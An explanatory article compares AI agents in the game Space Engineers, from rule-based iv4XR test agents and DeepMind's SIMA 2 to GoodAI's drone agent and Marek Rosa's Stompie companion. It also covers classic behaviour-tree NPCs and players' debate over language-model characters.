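The iv4XR agents had less freedom, but much stricter checks on their results. In one test that Davidson and colleagues describe, the agent goes to a large battery, and the test checks that the battery's integrity is at its maximum. The agent then grinds the battery, and the test checks that no more than half of the integrity is left. A person chose both conditions in advance and the integrity values come from the game, whereas with HALLM the model decides when the task is done.

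| | iv4XR agents in Space Engineers | AI People characters, July 2023 | HALLM in a Python terminal | Drone agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the goals** | Testers | Designers describe the character; new goals follow from completed tasks | The user | The user |
| **Who chooses the steps** | Rules written by people; TESTAR picks at random from the available actions | The language model, within the game's actions | The language model, one or more lines of code at a time | The language model, with close guidance from the user at first |
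| **What the agent observes** | Exact data on the astronaut and nearby blocks | Observations and recent events, as text | Terminal output and the user's messages | Terminal output, retrieved memories and the user's feedback |
| **What counts as success** | Conditions that the program checks against the game's data | Completing the planned tasks; Rosa published no exact criterion | The model calls `done` | The drone flies the pattern the user asked for; Rosa published no score |
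| **Repeatability** | Fixed rules in most tests, but the game's physics varies | Low, since small changes to the prompt can change the reply | Replies can vary, though others can run the code | Replies can vary, but saved functions stay the same |
| **Memory** | Stored observations of the game world | Vector database of events, plans and skills | The current context window | Working, long-term and episodic memory, plus saved functions |

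The two kinds of agent also remember different things. An iv4XR agent remembers where a door is, but it does not get better at opening doors unless a programmer improves its tactics. The drone agent could reuse a function it had written in an earlier task, which is closer to what people mean by learning.

Developers partly choose what an agent observes. According to Pastor Ricós and colleagues, an iv4XR agent in Space Engineers can observe all of a structure's blocks when it is close and none when it is far away. Prasetya and colleagues warn that an agent with access to everything might do things that no player would. But exact data on every block in a structure would greatly help an agent that builds, because it would not have to work out from a picture which side of a block is free. A language model could receive this data as text.

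The iv4XR agents were not perfectly repeatable either. Their library lets a programmer choose whether an agent takes the first suitable action on a list or a random suitable one. A language model adds another source of variation, which makes bugs harder to reproduce. Rosa saw the same variation as an attraction in AI People, and described the characters' behaviour as "unpredictable, realistic, and amusing".

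## Later agents inside the games: SIMA 2 and Stompie

Two years after GoodAI's 2023 agents, another company's agent with a language model at its core did play Space Engineers. Google DeepMind announced the agent, SIMA 2, in November 2025. DeepMind built it on Google's Gemini model and licensed the games it needed from their studios. Keen Software House contributed Space Engineers, and according to its *DeepMind's SIMA 2 Learns, Plays, and Explores in Space Engineers* (2025), DeepMind used the game both to train the agent and to test it.

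### An agent that plays from the screen

The iv4XR agents read exact data about blocks through a plugin. SIMA 2 gets no such data. The SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, describes an agent that has the same picture and the same controls as a human player:

1. At intervals, the agent receives the latest frame of the game's video, at a resolution of 720p.
2. The model reads this frame together with recent ones, the user's instructions and its own earlier reasoning and replies.
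3. It generates text in a fixed format, which can contain reasoning, a reply to the user and a batch of actions.
4. An ordinary program turns the actions into mouse clicks, mouse movements and presses of any of 96 keys.

To weld a block, such an agent has to find the block in the picture, walk up to it and move the mouse until the cursor is on a solid part. Gemini could hardly play this way without special training. DeepMind tried two versions in its ten training environments, including Space Engineers. Gemini Flash-Lite, the small, fast version used in SIMA 2, succeeded in 3.2 percent of the automatically scored tasks, and the more capable Gemini Pro in 7.0 percent.

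DeepMind then trained Flash-Lite mainly on recordings of people playing. Some people played freely and described their actions afterwards. Others worked in pairs, with one person giving live instructions and the other carrying them out. The recordings from pairs are better evidence of what an instruction means, because the instruction came before the action and caused it. The recordings contain no reasoning, so DeepMind used Gemini Pro to add reasoning and dialogue to a small number of good ones.

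In the last stage, the agent practised by itself. Each exercise consisted of a saved game, an instruction and an automated check, and the agent received a reward for passing the check.

DeepMind shows the Space Engineers result only as a bar in a chart, without a number. Across all the training environments, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and came close to experienced human players. How much this means for Space Engineers depends on the tasks, because a program did all the scoring there, using text and colours on the screen and the agent's key presses. In six other games, human raters watched videos of the agent. The program can score a task that brings up a message or opens a menu, but it would miss a thruster that faces the wrong way, since the game displays no message about it.

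Many tasks were also very short, some with a time limit of three seconds. DeepMind's examples of construction tasks are crafting a stone axe, repairing a wall and setting up a portable refiner. The SIMA Team reports that, among other weaknesses, the agent still has a short memory and struggles with long, multi-step tasks and precise mouse and keyboard control. An agent building in Space Engineers would face all three problems. Neither DeepMind's report nor Keen's announcement describes SIMA 2 building a ship or a station.

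The closest the SIMA 2 report comes to construction is in ASKA, a Viking survival game that DeepMind had kept out of the agent's initial training. In that game, one Gemini model set tasks for the agent, another scored its attempts, and DeepMind trained the agent on the results. Afterwards, the agent could build a shelter within an hour, with a person telling it what to do next.

### Deciding what to do and how to do it

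SIMA 2 both plans and controls the mouse. DeepMind also tried splitting the work with Gemini Pro, which periodically reviewed recent video, gave SIMA 2 its next instruction and kept a written summary as a longer memory. The two models built a campfire by following a diagram.

GoodAI divides the work between the language model and other software more sharply in Prometheus, its project for drones that fly indoors without a pilot or GPS. Four engineers built two prototype drones and a charging dock in four months. In November 2025, a reader of Rosa's post about the project asked how a language model, which works with text, could fly a drone. Someone, apparently Rosa, replied that the model doesn't control the motors. It receives the goal and a text description of the camera image, then outputs function calls such as `take_off()`, `move_to(x,y,z)` or `rotate(90)`, which a separate controller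 on the drone carries out.

The drone maps its surroundings as it flies and uses the map to avoid obstacles, so the language model can send it to a point on the other side of a table without planning a route around the table. The model ran in the cloud, so the prototype needed a connection, although GoodAI wants the drones to work where there is no signal. The prototype also had trouble with glass and very narrow corridors, and a better plan from the language model would not help it detect glass.

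A builder in Space Engineers could work the same way. The model could call a function to weld a particular block, and ordinary code would walk the astronaut into range, aim at a solid part and hold the welder there until the block was complete. This would handle most of what makes the game hard to play from the screen. The model would still have to decide which block comes next and which way it faces, and the code would carry out those decisions even if they were wrong.

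The disadvantage of function calls is that programmers have to write every function and connect it to the game, and the agent can do only what those functions allow. SIMA 2 needs no plugin and can, in principle, try anything a player can do with a keyboard and mouse.

### Stompie in Space Engineers 2

Rosa's own experiment inside the games is Stompie, an AI companion that he calls his "AI colleague and son". Until shortly before the experiment, Stompie's only body was a small XGO robot. Rosa (2026), in *Marek’s Dev Diary*, published a video on 28 May of its second session in Space Engineers 2, the sequel that Keen is still developing. In the video, Stompie:

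- makes gestures and moves in a crouch;
- follows Rosa around;
- takes a seat;
- switches lights on and off;
- moves uranium from a cargo container into its backpack, and from there into another container;
- opens doors.

A program called StompieLive connects Stompie to the game, letting it observe its surroundings and control its character. Stompie can also talk with Rosa and see him through a laptop camera. Rosa did not say whether the observations arrive as pictures, text or exact game data, or whether Stompie acts through function calls like those of the Prometheus drones. He also did not name the model behind Stompie or say how often an action failed.

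Rosa's list of next steps still included carrying out several actions in a row, so Stompie probably handled one request at a time in May. The most complex task in the video is moving the uranium, which takes two transfers in the right order and involves two different containers. A builder has to do much the same to fetch steel plates. But Stompie used only what was already there and placed no blocks during the session. The iv4XR test agents had gone further in that respect, although people wrote those agents' goals.

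Rosa's next steps also included acting without being asked, reflexes for attack and defence, and picking up items. He listed piloting a ship, drilling, welding and grinding as "maybe later". He wrote that the project had started as an experiment but that he now felt strongly about this direction.

Rosa described no further session in his diaries of 4 and 11 June, 30 July, 20 and 27 August or 3 September. In the 30 July diary, he had Stompie comment on a player's video about game design. Stompie wrote that a reactor, a gyroscope, a cockpit and thrusters can become a fighter or a freighter once a player arranges them. This is a fair description of the game, but it does not show Stompie building in it.

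Rosa did work on drilling that summer, but on the hand drill that players use. He explained on 13 August that the game had detected contact mostly from a simplified internal version of the terrain, so the drill could sometimes mine what looked like empty air. The team changed the check to use the surface that the player sees. Under the old check, an agent that read the internal terrain data and one that looked at the screen could also have reached different conclusions about whether the drill was touching rock.

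### The games' ordinary characters

During the same months, Keen was adding many software-controlled characters to both games, and these are easy to mistake for agents like Stompie. When a player asked Rosa on 30 July whether people would be able to instruct their own NPCs as he does Stompie, he answered that the new ones were "classic AI NPCs, so not Stompie level intelligence and relationship", but that this might come later.

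The NPCs in Space Engineers 2 use behaviour trees. A behaviour tree is a branching set of conditions and actions that designers write and the game checks repeatedly to choose what a character does next. In the version Rosa described in early June, a character patrols its area until it hears something or partially glimpses someone. It then investigates, and attacks if it gets a clear view of a target. If nothing more happens, it eventually resumes its patrol. Rosa had shown in May that characters could also take cover and shoot around either corner of it, and that developers could set each character's priorities.

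A playtest in July showed how such rules can go wrong. A character under fire looked for the closest place where the player couldn't see it, but the rule didn't check the route there. If that place was behind the player, the character ran straight past him and was easy to shoot. Designers can find and correct a fault like this in the tree, which is much harder when a language model has made the choice.

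Pathfinding, the other main part of the system, works out how a character can get from one place to another. According to Keen Software House's *"Hostile Encounters" Update Live Now!* (2026), this is harder than in an ordinary shooting game because any route may disappear when players dig away the ground, rebuild or remove buildings, or move or crash ships. In August, Rosa showed a character finding its way through a ship with closed doors, and a week later showed characters in the first game walking on moving, rotating grids. By September, according to Rosa, NPCs in the sequel could warn their allies, retreat when badly hurt and look for new cover if someone destroyed the old one.

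A Stompie that could build would need this too, because it would have to find its way around a structure while changing it. In the May post, Rosa thanked Petr Minarik, the developer integrating NPCs into the sequel, which suggests that Stompie's character may already use some of the NPC code. For NPCs that pilot ships, Rosa plans to reuse the function of the flight block, which players use to make ships fly themselves, so whatever chooses the destination will not have to control the thrusters, as with Prometheus.

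These characters reached players well before anything like Stompie did. In April 2026, Keen Software House's *Who Are They?!?* (2026) announced characters for the trading stations in the first Space Engineers. The sequel got its first combat NPCs on 19 October. Keen Software House's *Warfare 3 Revealed* (2026) then announced hostile and friendly characters throughout the first game's existing encounters, and Rosa wrote on 26 November that this update was out. Keen describes them patrolling, fighting and going about their business, but not building anything.

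### What players thought of Stompie

Players argued about the May video in the comments under Rosa's post. Many were delighted, and some wanted a crew that would mine, weld and fight on request. Others asked Rosa to keep language models out of the main game, or at least make them optional.

A player of 13 years made the most detailed objection. In his experience, characters driven by language models invent false lore and describe things that don't exist in the game. He also thought they would slow down a game that was already struggling, with the demanding water simulation still to come. Some of his friends refused on principle to buy any game that included the technology. Another player worried about the damage to Keen's reputation, and a third, who liked Stompie, asked that players without such a companion not be disadvantaged. A commenter favoured the idea in general but thought Keen should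 finish the base game first.

Rosa himself had listed making things up as one of the difficulties with such characters in 2024. A program can check a claim about uranium against the contents of a container, but it can't so easily check a story about a space station's history.

How serious the performance objection is depends on where the model runs, which Rosa has not said. A model in a data centre would put little extra load on the player's computer, but someone would have to pay for it, as subscribers to AI People did. A model on the player's own machine would use memory and processing power that the game also needs. The game's speed was a source of frustration at the time, and Keen devoted much of its August update to it.

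The most active supporter replied that language models could make NPCs a thousand times better and that most players would welcome them. He suggested an off switch, and argued that even without one, someone would soon make a mod (a player-made addition to the game) that removed the characters. Removing them doesn't fully answer the objection, because if Keen has balanced the mining and fighting around having a companion, a player without one is left with a harder game. Both sides judged what most players want only from their own impressions and the comments on a developer's blog, where enthusiasts are likely to be overrepresented.

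One of the enthusiasts, Mehmet Başar, had already brought language models to the first game. He released SpaceGPT, a mod for interacting with AI-driven NPCs, in April 2026, and wrote that he had spent months trying to bring the game's grids and factions to life. He did not mention the mod building anything. Rosa replied that he knew SpaceGPT because a colleague had shown it at a team meeting, and he invited Başar to a video call about NPCs. Two weeks later, in the comments on Rosa's diary of 11 June, Başar wrote that he had sent three emails and had not yet heard back.
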